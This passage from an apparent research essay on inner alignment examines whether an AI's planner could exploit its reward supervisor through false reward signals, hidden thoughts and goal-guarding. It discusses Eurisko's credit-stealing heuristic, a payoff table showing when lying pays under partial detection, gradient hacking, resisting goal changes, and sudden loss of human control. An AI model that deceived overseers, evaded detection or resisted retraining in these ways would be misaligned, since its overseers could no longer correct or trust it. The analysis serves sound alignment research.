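But that doesn't show that it values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other goal, and their test can't distinguish between these motives. Pleasing a grader is also very different from seizing control of the reward. The test covers coding tasks, where reinforcement learning has been especially intense, so the same model might be much less reward-seeking in an ordinary conversation.

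### Are the modules agents?

Talking about what the planner wants may itself be a mistake. Demski and Garrabrant had already conceded that their straw agent was unrealistic in this respect. In a 2025 discussion, a commenter asked how the brainstem can supervise something so much smarter than itself. Byrnes went further in his reply, saying that neither subsystem is a self-contained agent with goals and that people shouldn't talk about them as if they were.

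He added that someone who insisted on talking that way could say the supervisor "wants" people to eat more under certain conditions, and that taking Ozempic, a drug that reduces appetite, subverts this desire. Other examples would be caffeine, melatonin and the stimulant Adderall.

The commenter agreed that the two subsystems are parts of one agent, and replaced "supervise" with "act as the critic for". But he thought drugs were an example of a different kind of failure, because they are products of many people working together. He expected the planner to learn the supervisor's weaknesses and exploit them without any technology.

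He compared the two modules to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images, for example, and another is trained to tell them from real ones. He granted that the analogy was loose. But the first network gets better at fooling the second because training strengthens whatever gets past the second, so we don't need to assume that the first wants to deceive it.

So the hypothesis doesn't need the modules to be agents. Accidental exploitation only requires that one module's output earn reward from another module that makes mistakes. Reward-seeking and goal-guarding do need goals, but those goals can belong to the whole system. For example, someone who takes Ozempic to lose weight has a goal, knows roughly what governs their appetite and acts to change it. This doesn't require their cortex to be a separate agent with its own goals, or anyone to be deceived. The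 example is also closer to goal-guarding than to wireheading, since the person gives up some of the pleasure of eating for something else.

MIRI's sequence explains why keeping agents out of a system may be harder than it sounds. A system that builds houses could assign the staircase to a part whose only goal is to build stairs, and that part might build them even when they make the house worse. Designers could instead use a part that has no goals and only searches through staircase designs. But for harder problems, a wide enough search may turn up a mesa-optimiser with a goal of its own, so a module that starts without goals may not stay that way.

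### What survives without intent

If the planner exploits errors only by accident, the claim that it can set off false reward signals still holds almost entirely, because a thought that an assessor overrates gets too much reward and so tends to recur. But the error has to increase reward, and it has to last. The commenter pointed out that a spider detector can have flaws without causing much trouble, because nothing in the cortex is working hard to exploit them. And where the supervisor's own sensors expose an error, the ground truth corrects it.

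A planner can conceal bad behaviour in a weaker sense without wanting to deceive its supervisor. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that a reward function that judges an AI by whether its behaviour looks good or bad can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things". It penalises only the bad behaviour it detects, so undetected bad behaviour can become more common, and the result looks like concealment even if the planner doesn't know it is being watched. But such a planner couldn't adapt in advance if the supervisor gained a new sensor, so it would carry on as before and get caught. Unlike the agent that Bengio and colleagues describe, it also wouldn't behave well while waiting for a better opportunity.

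The claim that the planner can block updates to its goals mostly fails, because the planner would have to foresee an update and avoid it. Something similar can happen by accident, though. If a dog bites you and you then avoid dogs, you also avoid the harmless dogs that would have cured your fear. You do this because you are afraid of dogs, not because you want to stay afraid.

The claim that cheating gets easier as the planner becomes more capable is partly right, because a wider search finds more of the supervisor's errors, as Garrabrant pointed out. Suppose many plans are equally good, but the supervisor's scores contain random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The supervisor will overrate the highest-scoring of ten plans by about 1.5 on average, and the highest-scoring of a thousand by about 3.2. This example assumes that the supervisor's errors stay the same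 size as the planner improves. It also leaves out the extra danger from a planner that understands the supervisor and deliberately looks for its errors.

Accidental exploitation may also become more deliberate. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a patchwork of habits does badly in new situations that none of the habits fit. A system that also has some idea of what earns reward can use it in those situations, and further training will then strengthen the more general motive of earning reward. They think a patchwork might still be enough if training uses only a few kinds of reward.

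Højmark and colleagues found something consistent with this in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They compared the ordinary model with a version trained to cheat on coding tests. When they reversed what the documents said the grader preferred, the ordinary model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for the version trained to cheat.

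## Could the planner reward itself with false signals?

In Byrnes's account of the salt experiment, the supervisor rewards a rat for expecting salt before any salt arrives. This seems to let the planner cheat. A hungry rat's planner can generate thoughts of food at any time, so if the thought alone earns reward, it could keep imagining food instead of getting the rat to look for some.

A commenter on *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* raised this puzzle in late 2020. To choose dinner, they picture several dishes, notice which one seems most appetising, and order it. They can judge how much they would enjoy a dish by picturing it, but they feel no urge to keep picturing it while they wait for the delivery. The planner seems to get information about a reward from the supervisor without getting the reward itself.

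The commenter then argued more generally that if the planner chooses what expectation to report, it has no reason to report the truth. It could raise the report to the maximum, collect a one-off reward for the increase, leave the report there, and go on seeking real rewards as before.

### The magic cupboard

Byrnes gave two answers. The first is that the planner can't expect whatever it likes. Its model of the world learns by prediction, keeping ideas that match what happens next and discarding those that don't. If a door handle has clicked every time you opened the door, you will expect a click next time whether you want to or not. Ideas also have to fit together, so you can't picture something standing still and dancing at once.

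The other answer is that a thought has many parts, each with its own learned value. Suppose you are very hungry, have no food, and tell yourself that you will open the cupboard and find food that has magically appeared. Finding food is attractive, but the thought also includes "I am fooling myself", and the last ten times you had that idea, things turned out worse than you had hoped. If finding food is worth 6, fooling yourself is worth −8, and the values simply add up, the whole thought is worth −2 and the planner drops it. You can't leave out the unpleasant part, because it has predicted correctly in similar situations, so prediction learning keeps bringing it back.

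Byrnes also suggested that thinking about something activates the planner's concepts weakly, expecting it activates them more strongly, and experiencing it activates them most strongly. Daydreaming about a meal would then produce only a faint version of the signal from eating one. He acknowledged that this was vague and unjustified, and he did not say how the brain combines the values of a thought's parts.

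The commenter pointed out that hungry people salivate when they imagine food, and that this doesn't seem to wear off. Byrnes thought it would if the thought never led to a meal for weeks, but he wasn't sure. Either way, imagining a meal can trigger a bodily reaction meant for a real one, at least for a while. We can't tell by introspection whether imagining a meal also produces reward. Experiments on whether animals can raise their own dopamine at will are a better guide.

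Both of Byrnes's answers also work only if the disappointment happens. He gives the example of someone who likes the idea that a wad of cash has appeared in their wallet. Looking in the wallet would correct the idea, so they may avoid looking, or look and decide that they must have already put the money in the bank. Byrnes calls this a known human foible. He expects such avoidance to fail eventually, because the disappointment, when it comes, lowers the value of every idea that helped to delay it.

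### Taking the reward back

In a correction in the post, Byrnes also revised the reward rule so that the supervisor rewards *changes* in how strongly the planner expects salt. The planner gets some reward when it first has the idea and more as the idea grows into a definite plan, but loses reward if it drops the idea. He thought this might be related to potential-based reward shaping, a technique from reinforcement learning. Working through that technique shows when daydreaming earns the planner reward.

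Let Φ be the strength of the planner's anticipation, from 0 to 1. Suppose there is no food, but the planner can imagine food at a strength of 0.8. Let the discount γ be 0.9, so a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its size. The table compares three rules the supervisor could use.

| Reward at each step | Start imagining | Each further step of imagining | Stop | Total if the planner stops one step later | Total if it never stops |
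|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(next) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Φ(next) − Φ(now) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| γΦ(next) − Φ(now) | 0.72 | −0.08 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Under the rule in the top row, the planner should imagine food forever. Each step gives a reward of 0.8, and the discounted total is 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 8.

The middle row uses the plain difference, which is Byrnes's correction taken literally. It removes most of the problem, but the planner still gains 0.08 by starting and then stopping, because the reward comes one step before the penalty and the planner discounts the penalty. If it never stops, it keeps the whole 0.8. The commenter noticed this second problem and suggested that holding an image in mind takes effort, so the planner would have to keep making that effort for a single gain.

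The bottom rule gives the planner such a penalty. The planner receives a reward of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 when it starts to imagine. If it stops one step later, it receives a penalty of 0.8, which is discounted to 0.72, so the total is 0. If it holds the image indefinitely, it receives a penalty of 0.08 at every step after the first. The discounted sum of those penalties is 0.08 × 9 = 0.72, so the total is again 0.

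The plain difference equals the bottom rule plus (1 − γ)Φ(next). Since 1 − γ is 0.1 here, the plain difference still rewards the planner for daydreaming, at a tenth of the rate in the top row.

Real meals keep their value under the bottom rule. Suppose the planner values an anticipated meal at 0.8 and eats it one step later, for a reward of 1. It gets 0.72 at once and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when it eats, which is worth 0.18 after discounting. The total is 0.9, which is what a reward of 1 one step away would be worth without any reward for anticipation.

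This resolves the commenter's puzzle about choosing dinner. They concluded that the planner can use the size of the reward to judge how good a dish would be, even though it has to give the reward back when it stops imagining. The supervisor doesn't need a separate channel for hypothetical rewards, or even to distinguish the planner's real predictions from ideas it is just trying out.

### Why the sums come out even

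The bottom rule comes from Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which behaviour is best, whatever function Φ is. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the problem, any other change except rescaling the rewards may cause a worse behaviour to earn the most reward.

The proof that the rule is safe rests on cancellation. The planner gains Φ when it enters a situation and loses the same Φ when it leaves, so everything between the beginning and the end drops out. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes the result for a run of *N* steps as

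*U*_Φ = *U* + γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start),

where *U* is the total reward without the addition and *U*_Φ is the total with it. The planner can't change Φ(start), because it is already in that situation. If γ is below 1, the term with Φ(end) shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

This works for any Φ, so it answers the commenter's objection about dishonest reports better than Byrnes's correction does. A planner could report an anticipation of 0.8 or 800 and would gain nothing from either in the long run.

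A 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, described in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides of the same title as the paper on the theorem, shows what can happen without such a rule. They trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The slides include a simplified version in which every step loses 1 point and moving in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so circling eventually earns more than the 100 points for arriving. If each step back also loses the bonus of 3, circling loses points overall.

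Under the theorem, rewarding anticipation never changes which behaviour is best, and the usual reason to do it is to speed up learning. A planner that gets some reward for progress can start learning before it reaches the final reward, and Ng, Harada and Russell reported substantial reductions in learning time. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that such a planner makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. A reward for anticipation therefore works like a built-in first guess, which the planner can correct through experience.

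That would suit the salt-starved rats, which had never tasted salt while short of it and so needed a guess that a real taste could then confirm. But it also shows a limit of the theorem, which concerns the best behaviour and covers little of what a planner does while it is still learning. A false signal can influence an inexperienced planner until the planner learns that nothing follows the signal.

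### Conditions that could fail

The theorem also assumes several things that might not hold in a brain or an AI.

- **Φ depends only on the current state.** For daydreams, the state has to include what the planner is thinking. Grześ notes that Φ may also change over time under fairly mild conditions, which matters because hunger comes and goes. But the supervisor must take back what it actually paid. If it pays for an anticipation of 0.8 and then, when the appetite has passed, takes back only 0.1, the planner keeps most of the reward.
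- **The supervisor and the planner discount the future equally.** Suppose the supervisor uses 0.9 but the planner is impatient and uses 0.5. Starting to imagine still pays 0.72, but holding the image forever now costs the planner only 0.08 in total, so daydreaming gains it 0.64.
- **If γ is exactly 1, every course of action eventually reaches a final state.** In that case the bottom rule is the same as the plain difference. The theorem avoids the endless daydream by assuming that it can't happen, and it also requires Φ to be 0 in the final state.
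- **Φ counts as zero wherever the run ends.** Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One pays nothing but has a Φ of 1,000, and the other pays 100 but has a Φ of 10. With γ at 0.9, the worthless ending scores 900 and the good one 109, so the planner picks the wrong one.

Grześ's example matters for any planner that looks only a limited distance ahead. Suppose the hungry planner adds up its rewards over three steps and is still imagining food at the end. It gains 0.72, then loses 0.08 twice, for a discounted total of about 0.58. The penalty that would cancel this gain comes after the third step, so imagining food looks worthwhile. Counting Φ as zero at the horizon corrects this error. So does a well-trained value function, because Klassen's slides show that the extra reward lowers the true value of every state by exactly Φ. A planner that has learned those values would account for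 the 0.8 still to be deducted.

No evidence so far shows that the brain uses the exact formula. In the loop Byrnes now describes, the reward for a thought is based on its own scores. If the supervisor rewards high scores and never subtracts that reward later, it is using something closer to the rule in the top row, and the planner's honesty depends on the scores being accurate. Robot designers face the same choice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot walking, compares direct shaping, which rewards Φ itself, with shaping that rewards improvement in Φ.

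### The camper who stops seeing spiders

For the scores to stay accurate, some parts of the system have to keep reporting problems even when doing so lowers the planner's reward. The thought "I am fooling myself" protects the planner only if the planner can't learn to stop producing it.

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes illustrates what could go wrong by imagining a human brain redesigned with a single learning rule. Whenever something very bad happens, the rule changes connections all over the brain to make that less likely to happen again in similar situations. Ned, the first person to get the new brain, is camping in the Australian outback when something scuttling nearby wakes him. He looks and sees a huge spider coming straight at him.

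The rule then makes camping in the outback less appealing to Ned, as its designer intended. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to recognise a moving black shape as a spider. All three changes reduce how often Ned's brain registers a spider running at him, but only the reduced appeal of camping makes him encounter fewer spiders.

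The same thing would happen to an assessor. Suppose it predicts food at 0.8 and no food comes. Its prediction falls towards 0 if it learns to be accurate. But if it learns to increase reward, and higher predictions bring more reward, its prediction rises to its maximum whether or not there is any food.

Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains why learning to predict and learning to act need different treatment. A predictor that gets something wrong can observe the right answer and move towards it, but a bad outcome doesn't show which action was at fault or what would have happened otherwise. One common design therefore pairs a critic, which learns to predict how much reward is coming, with an actor, which learns from whether that prediction rises or falls after each action.

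In Byrnes's summary, Demski calls the part that learns to get reward "instrumental" and the part that must not learn this way "epistemic". If the critic learned to maximise reward too, its predictions would no longer help the actor tell good actions from bad ones.

Byrnes thinks the brain keeps its training signals separate for this reason. Early sensory processing seems to learn purely by prediction. Some later visual areas seem to get a separate reward for noticing important things, good or bad. The assessors learn from ground truth. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which compute the reward, seem to do almost no learning. If they learned to maximise a signal they compute themselves, they could just increase it directly.

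Byrnes's best example of separate signals is a young songbird that has to learn its song and also decide how much time to spend practising. If a single reward rose with the quality of the song, practice would be least rewarding for the birds that needed it most. According to Byrnes, evolution solved this by giving the part of the brain that controls the song more reward when the song sounds better, and the part that allocates time more reward for practising when the song sounds worse.

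The drawback of this separation is that a supervisor that can ignore the planner's false reassurances will sometimes ignore true ones as well. For example, Byrnes knows that a narrow footbridge over a ravine is safe, but his brainstem reacts as if it weren't, so he turns back and misses the rest of the walk.

Keeping reward away from the epistemic part stops it from learning overly favorable beliefs, but doesn't remove the danger that *Embedded Agency* describes, where the instrumental part fools the epistemic part. The instrumental part can still control what the epistemic part sees. Even in an ordinary brain, opening your eyes is an action, so reward could teach someone not to look. The reflex that turns the eyes towards a scuttling shape helps because the planner doesn't control it, and a reward for noticing bad news helps too. But these protections cover only dangers that shaped our evolution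 or that a designer anticipated, so people have no reflex to check their bank balance, for example.

### A rule that took credit for others' work

Eurisko, an early AI program, shows what can happen when the credit system isn't protected. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1976 and ran the program at Stanford University. It worked with heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could invent new ones, including rules for inventing rules. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, each concept in the program had a score called Worth, with a maximum of 1,000, and a record of who or what had created it. At first all the records named Lenat, but as the program ran, more and more named one of its own heuristics.

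*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports that one of the first heuristics the program invented, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but couldn't see what it did that was so good. When they watched it closely, they found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This fits the definition of a false reward signal, because H59 received credit meant for rules that helped to make a discovery, although it hadn't helped. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that H59 had a goal or a model of the credit system. Eurisko produced many variants of its rules, and this one happened to do something that received credit under the scoring system.

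Demski describes a similar failure in the learning systems that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. Small rules passed credit to one another for useful work, and parasitic rules accumulated credit by activating useful ones while contributing nothing.

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, which would have included any safeguard he added. He finally put a small amount of code on a protected level that the rest of the program could not modify. Byrnes's picture of the hypothalamus and brainstem is similar, since the learning that reward drives cannot change the parts that compute reward.

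There is little evidence for this story. It takes up one paragraph of Lenat's paper, and according to LessWrong's reference page on Eurisko, nobody outside the project had the code until after Lenat died in 2023. But the mechanism is simple enough to be believable, and Lenat had little reason to invent a fault in his own program.

A protected level would not have stopped another kind of exploitation that Lenat reports. Eurisko designed fleets for a tournament of a space-battle game called Traveller, and it won partly by finding loopholes. One rule said that a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so that 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 people, which was still enough to operate the ship. Eurisko did this without changing the rules or the scoring. The rules rewarded a design that their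 writers had not meant to reward. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, and Eurisko found another winning fleet.

### False signals that get through

Together, these defences deal fairly well with imagined rewards. Prediction learning makes them hard to believe, an assessor that learns from ground truth comes to discount them, and the right reward rule takes back any credit they earned. If the planner can't reach the supervisor's code, it can't award itself credit as H59 did. The crudest version of the hypothesis, in which the planner relies on imaginary rewards, is therefore unlikely in a well-built system.

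But all of them assume that the supervisor's own measurements are correct. The theorem cancels only the reward for anticipation, not the original reward, *r*. If the planner can produce *r* by fooling a sensor, as with the picture of a diamond over the camera lens, it keeps that reward. The assessors would even learn to predict the fake reward accurately, because it would appear in the ground truth every time. The same is true if the planner tampers with the mechanism that computes the reward.

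False signals can also last when the supervisor has nothing to measure them against. The body soon registers a missing meal, but no inborn circuit can check the quality of a novel. If someone enjoys believing that their unfinished novel will be a success, the supervisor in Byrnes's model mostly defers to the value score, which then doesn't change. Unless the supervisor penalizes holding on to an expectation, the belief can remain rewarding for years.

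Other people could correct a writer's overly high opinion of a book, if the writer showed it to them. Similarly, a planner could avoid feedback that would correct an error that rewards it, without having to send any new false signal.

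## Could the planner hide its thoughts or protect its goals from change?

The planner can hide an error from the supervisor by withholding unfinished work, but the supervisor can also miss a thought while the planner is thinking it.

### Three ways to hide

Assessors learn from past cases, so they may not respond to a new thought. A student signing for a first loan may feel nothing at the words "variable interest rate", while an older borrower feels slightly sick. No assessor responds because nothing bad has followed that idea in the student's life so far, not because the student is suppressing any alarm.

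Byrnes thinks a capable AI is bound to have such thoughts. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his introductory series that he last revised in January 2026, he argues that intelligence consists mostly of having new ideas, and that a value function is most likely to misjudge new ideas. An AI might think of a new invention, of killing its operator or of opening a wormhole. Because these ideas are new, its value function evaluates them by matching parts of them to parts of old ideas. This gives some protection because many bad plans have familiar parts, as when a plan to rob a bank in an original way still involves robbing a bank.

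The supervisor may also misread a thought because a calming reaction pre-empts the reaction the thought would normally trigger. Byrnes suggested in April 2020 that this is one way people overcome a fear of spiders. As the inborn spider reaction begins, the planner triggers the inborn reaction for being safe and calm, so the supervisor never issues the penalty that goes with fear. This helps a patient in therapy, since most house spiders are harmless, but it would work equally well with a dangerous spider.

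The evidence for this kind of hiding is poor. Byrnes had no doubt that learning in the planner helps people overcome fears, but he ended this account with "Something like that?", and it relies on the reward rule he has since withdrawn. In his present model, an assessor learns from calm only when the supervisor produces it, as with David Burns on his ladder. So the assessor would be misled only if someone could bring on real calm while in danger.

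Finally, a planner may avoid a situation because it would install an unwanted goal, as when someone refuses a drug for fear of addiction. This can happen even if the assessors are working perfectly. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration" and cites his own choice never to smoke as an example.

### Why avoidance is the typical case

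In 2020 Byrnes chose avoidance as his "prototypical" example of a failure of inner alignment. He imagined that an all-powerful alien had designed the human brain and wanted people to take a certain drug. The alien gave the brain a detector for the drug's chemical signature and a rule that creates a craving whenever the detector fires. This works on anyone who tries the drug. It fails on people who know about the craving, because the detector fires only once the drug is in the body, and they can choose not to take it.

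The same weakness affects any supervisor that trains a planner through experience, since the planner chooses many of its own experiences. Avoiding an experience also takes very little knowledge. People who refuse heroin have usually just heard what it did to others, whereas a planner would need to know something about how an assessor responds in order to fool it.

Milder versions are common. Someone who overspends might freeze their credit card in a block of ice. Byrnes thinks practically every "productivity hack" is a scheme to manipulate one's future rewards. He also wrote that he would be reluctant to read nihilistic philosophers if he thought they might stop him caring about the future, and that this wasn't hypothetical.

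These examples don't prove that people are guarding their goals, because someone may refuse a drug for being illegal, expensive or bad for the heart. A cleaner test would be whether people refuse a drug that is legal, free and harmless apart from the craving it causes. Many probably would, but nobody in this discussion has tested that.

There is a general reason to expect goal-guarding, though. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a man who desperately wants to prevent nuclear war and is years into a disarmament project. If someone offers him a psychedelic drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him at peace with the world as it is, he will refuse, because the project will probably fail if he stops caring. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal about the distant future. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals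 to call for the same intermediate steps.

Byrnes considers wanting to keep one's current goals a very strong default, but not a certainty. People are often happy to see their desires change over the decades, and describe it as getting older and wiser. A cynic would say they had no choice and are making the best of it. People can also dislike their own desires, like the smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes. Byrnes thinks such conflicts almost always involve pride or shame about how others see us. Without something like that pride or shame, he expects an AI that wants to obey the law to want to keep that desire, because keeping it leads to the law being obeyed.

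For a programmer, whether avoidance is good or bad depends on the goals it protects. If an AI already has good goals, it should avoid whatever would corrupt them. But a new AI's goals start more or less random, and training has to change them. *The technical alignment problem* calls the result a "terrifying handoff". Early on, the AI is too incompetent to interfere with changes to its goals. By the time it can interfere, it needs to be corrigible, so that it doesn't want to. Byrnes leaves out the option of making interference impossible even for a highly intelligent AI, because he doesn't think it is realistic.

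### Reacting to the thought of the drug

Avoidance would be harder if the supervisor reacted to imagined events as well as real ones. A person has to think about a drug to decide against it, and if the thought alone could create the craving, the decision would come too late. Byrnes suggested in 2020 that an AI built this way might be easier to steer than a person. He later added that the brain already does something similar through the learning that trains its assessors.

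The salt-starved rats, for example, approached the lever because of a taste they only expected, so a rat in that state can't think about salt without its supervisor responding. But those rats had tasted salt before, which gave an assessor something to learn from. Someone who has never taken the drug has no assessor trained on its effects. When they imagine taking it, their assessors respond to the familiar parts, such as needles or a friend's illness. A supervisor that reacts to imagination can therefore make a familiar pleasure harder to avoid, but not a completely new one.

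It would also make mistakes of its own. If thoughts alone could install goals, so could false beliefs and vivid fiction.

### When the planner acts on a hidden plan

Hiding a thought doesn't hide the results of acting on it. Suppose a cook plans to grab a pan by its handle, not knowing that the handle is red-hot. The assessor for pain scores the plan 0, but the burn produces a ground truth of 8. If the assessor corrects half its error each time, it scores the same plan 4 after the first burn and 6 after the second. If the supervisor rejects any plan that scores 5 or more for pain, the cook stops after two burns.

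The assessor corrects a wrong score in the same way whether or not the planner disguised the plan on purpose, and a planner that did would then need a new disguise. This correction is the main limit on concealment, and it is a strong one for everyday matters like burns and hunger. It doesn't prevent avoidance, because a planner that stays away from an experience produces no results to learn from. It also fails when the supervisor can't sense the results, when they arrive too late, or when the situation never recurs.

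**Results the supervisor can't sense.** If the supervisor never sensed the burn, the ground truth and the score would both stay at 0. If the plan also brought some benefit, the plan's value would rise. Penalties for the cases the supervisor does catch may not solve this. Suppose the planner gains 2 from a successful lie and loses 10 from a caught one. The table gives the average gain per opportunity to lie.

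| Share of lies the supervisor would catch | Planner can't tell which, so it always lies | Planner can tell, so it lies only when safe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| 50% | −4.0 | +1.0 |

If a planner can't tell which lies the supervisor would catch, it does better to stop lying once the supervisor catches more than one lie in six. If it can tell, it gains from lying unless the supervisor catches every lie, and a heavier penalty doesn't change that. Real planners would fall somewhere between these two cases.

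In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that an AI punished for taking bait set by its developers will learn to recognise bait, but may still like the idea of breaking a rule and getting away with it. Similarly, if you buy a bad scone, you learn that this scone is bad, but you don't stop liking good scones. Byrnes also describes a prisoner whom the guards have caught and harshly punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, he will still try to escape.

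The prisoner is a flawed comparison because he wanted freedom long before the guards punished him for seeking it. An AI might never come to like breaking rules if every attempt had ended badly. Byrnes replies that some attempts will go unpunished, because an AI can learn to follow rules only by sometimes breaking them, and no supervisor catches every borderline case. That is plausible for small offences. He also argued that small offences lead smoothly to large ones, but after criticism he gave this argument less weight and accepted that it isn't decisive.

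He thinks a supervisor can do better only by rewarding or penalising thoughts as well as behaviour, and that human compassion works this way. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives an example in which an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV, so he presses it. By the tenth day, pressing it would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself.

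This needs an assessor that stops learning at the right times. Byrnes proposes that one assessor learns to recognise other people while there is a face, a voice or a touch to learn from. When nobody is there, it stops learning but still responds to thoughts about people. If it kept learning, every thought about someone far away would count as a false alarm, and compassion for absent people would fade. So a supervisor can respond to things it can't sense if it learns from missing sensory signals only when they are evidence. Byrnes considers rewards of this general kind necessary but not sufficient for a safe AI of the sort he studies. He expects curiosity, which also rewards thoughts, to make an AI harder to control.

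A correction has to reach the thought that caused the trouble, which is harder when the result comes much later. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a penalty of 8 that arrives fifty steps later counts for only about 0.04 at the start. A smoker's lungs may take decades to fail, and by then the supervisor has no record of the first cigarette. The smoker can still make the connection if a doctor explains it, but then the correction depends on the planner's beliefs about causes, which can be wrong. In Byrnes's example, if Tessa punches you and you mistake her for her identical twin Jessa, you will become nervous around Jessa. He adds that an AI that wanted to keep its goals might deliberately try to misdirect such corrections.

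Learning from a mistake helps only if there is a next time. Developers now deal with bad behaviour by switching the AI off, changing its rewards or training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an AI can foresee it and plan around it. He thinks humans could lose control of an AI all at once, since people tend not to launch coups until they are fairly confident of success. In that case, the supervisor would get its evidence too late to use it.

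### The objection from gradient descent

So far the supervisor has trained the planner with rewards and a limited set of other signals. Engineers have a more precise tool for training neural networks. A network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and gradient descent changes each one in proportion to its effect on the network's error. If *w* is a parameter, *L* measures the error and η sets the size of the step, the rule is

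*w* ← *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*.

A reward indicates whether things went well or badly, but not which part of the planner was responsible. Gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every parameter that affected the result. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose used this to argue that training works against hidden plots. If an AI is secretly planning to kill you, they wrote, "gradient descent will notice this" and make it less likely, because training can take apart the plot's circuits and reuse them for something that improves performance (quoted in Byrnes, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*).

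A small example shows why a hidden part would have difficulty resisting training. Suppose a network should output some number, but a hidden part adds *uv* to it, where *u* is the strength of the hidden part's signal and *v* is the strength of its connection to the output. Let the loss be *L* = ½(*uv*)². Then ∂*L*/∂*u* = *uv*² and ∂*L*/∂*v* = *u*²*v*. If *u* and *v* both start at 1 and the learning rate η is 0.1, one step reduces each to 0.9, so the unwanted addition falls from 1 to 0.81. A second step reduces it to about 0.68. Training weakens both the signal and the connection, so neither protects the other from change.

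A hidden part also couldn't protect itself by making the whole network fail if training altered it. Gradient descent responds only to the effect of a tiny change at the current step, so it would alter the part anyway and then reduce the resulting error. A hidden part could more easily survive cruder methods. A search that keeps whichever variant scores best can keep a useless part along with a useful one, much as Eurisko kept H59.

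In gradient hacking, part of a network steers the network's own training. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a discussion among people who tried to build an example by hand. They found no good example, but they couldn't prove that none exists. Their failure suggests that gradient hacking is hard to design. It is weaker evidence about what a very capable network might do. It is also weaker evidence about training in practice, where engineers cap the size of updates and average them over many examples, which can reduce the correction that training applies.

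### What gradients can't correct

In the small example, setting *v* to 0 makes both gradients 0. The hidden part then has no effect on the output, and training doesn't change it. Training also doesn't change a plan that would matter only in a situation that never arises in training.

Pope and Belrose's point about reuse partly answers this, because training can use idle circuits for other work. But it will do so only if small changes toward reuse reduce the error, and a large network may have spare capacity. The network may also need some of the circuits behind a plot, such as those for understanding people or planning ahead, for its ordinary tasks.

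More importantly, the training signal determines what counts as an error. If a grader mistakes a lie for the truth and gives it full marks, the precision of gradient descent becomes a disadvantage, because it strengthens every parameter that helped produce the lie.

In his reply to Pope and Belrose, Byrnes argues that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that millions of thoughts later their brain still hasn't necessarily overwritten it. He guesses that learning from reward prediction errors, which he expects to be the main process shaping desires in a brain-like AI, is a much cruder tool than gradient descent. Belrose responded in the comments on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, asking why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how we know that it isn't doing so.

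A desire that never affects behaviour may give the reward system nothing to correct, so its survival doesn't show that the system is crude. But by the same reasoning, gradient descent would have nothing to correct in an AI whose secret plan never affected its results in training.

They also disagree about which AIs the argument covers. Byrnes finds many of the essay's optimistic claims plausible for future AIs trained like today's language models, though he finds pessimistic accounts of those AIs plausible too. He denies that the claims apply to a brain-like AI. Belrose "flatly" denies that the argument depends on language models. She thinks it holds wherever developers align an AI with an optimiser that works directly on its internal parameters.

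The two kinds of learning can be combined. A value function can be a neural network that gradient descent adjusts to reduce the reward prediction error. That would make it very good at predicting reward, but it would not correct a reward that the supervisor gave by mistake.

Byrnes has also argued that the line between an AI and the algorithms that train it is arbitrary. If we count gradient updates and human feedback as parts of the system, then the system already contains parts that change the AI without sharing its current goals. On this view, a planner that resists its supervisor and a network that resists gradient descent face the same problem. This is a fair reason not to treat gradient descent as a special case. But gradient descent is equally precise wherever we draw the line, and a planner would still find it much harder to protect a plan from gradients than from a single reward.

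Gradient descent offers less protection against avoidance. The case against gradient hacking is strongest when a network learns from a fixed set of examples that it can't influence. In reinforcement learning, the planner's actions help determine which situations it learns from. If the planner never tries the drug, the training method gets no data about taking it, however precisely it can correct each parameter.

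## Does it get easier as the planner grows, and can the supervisor keep up?

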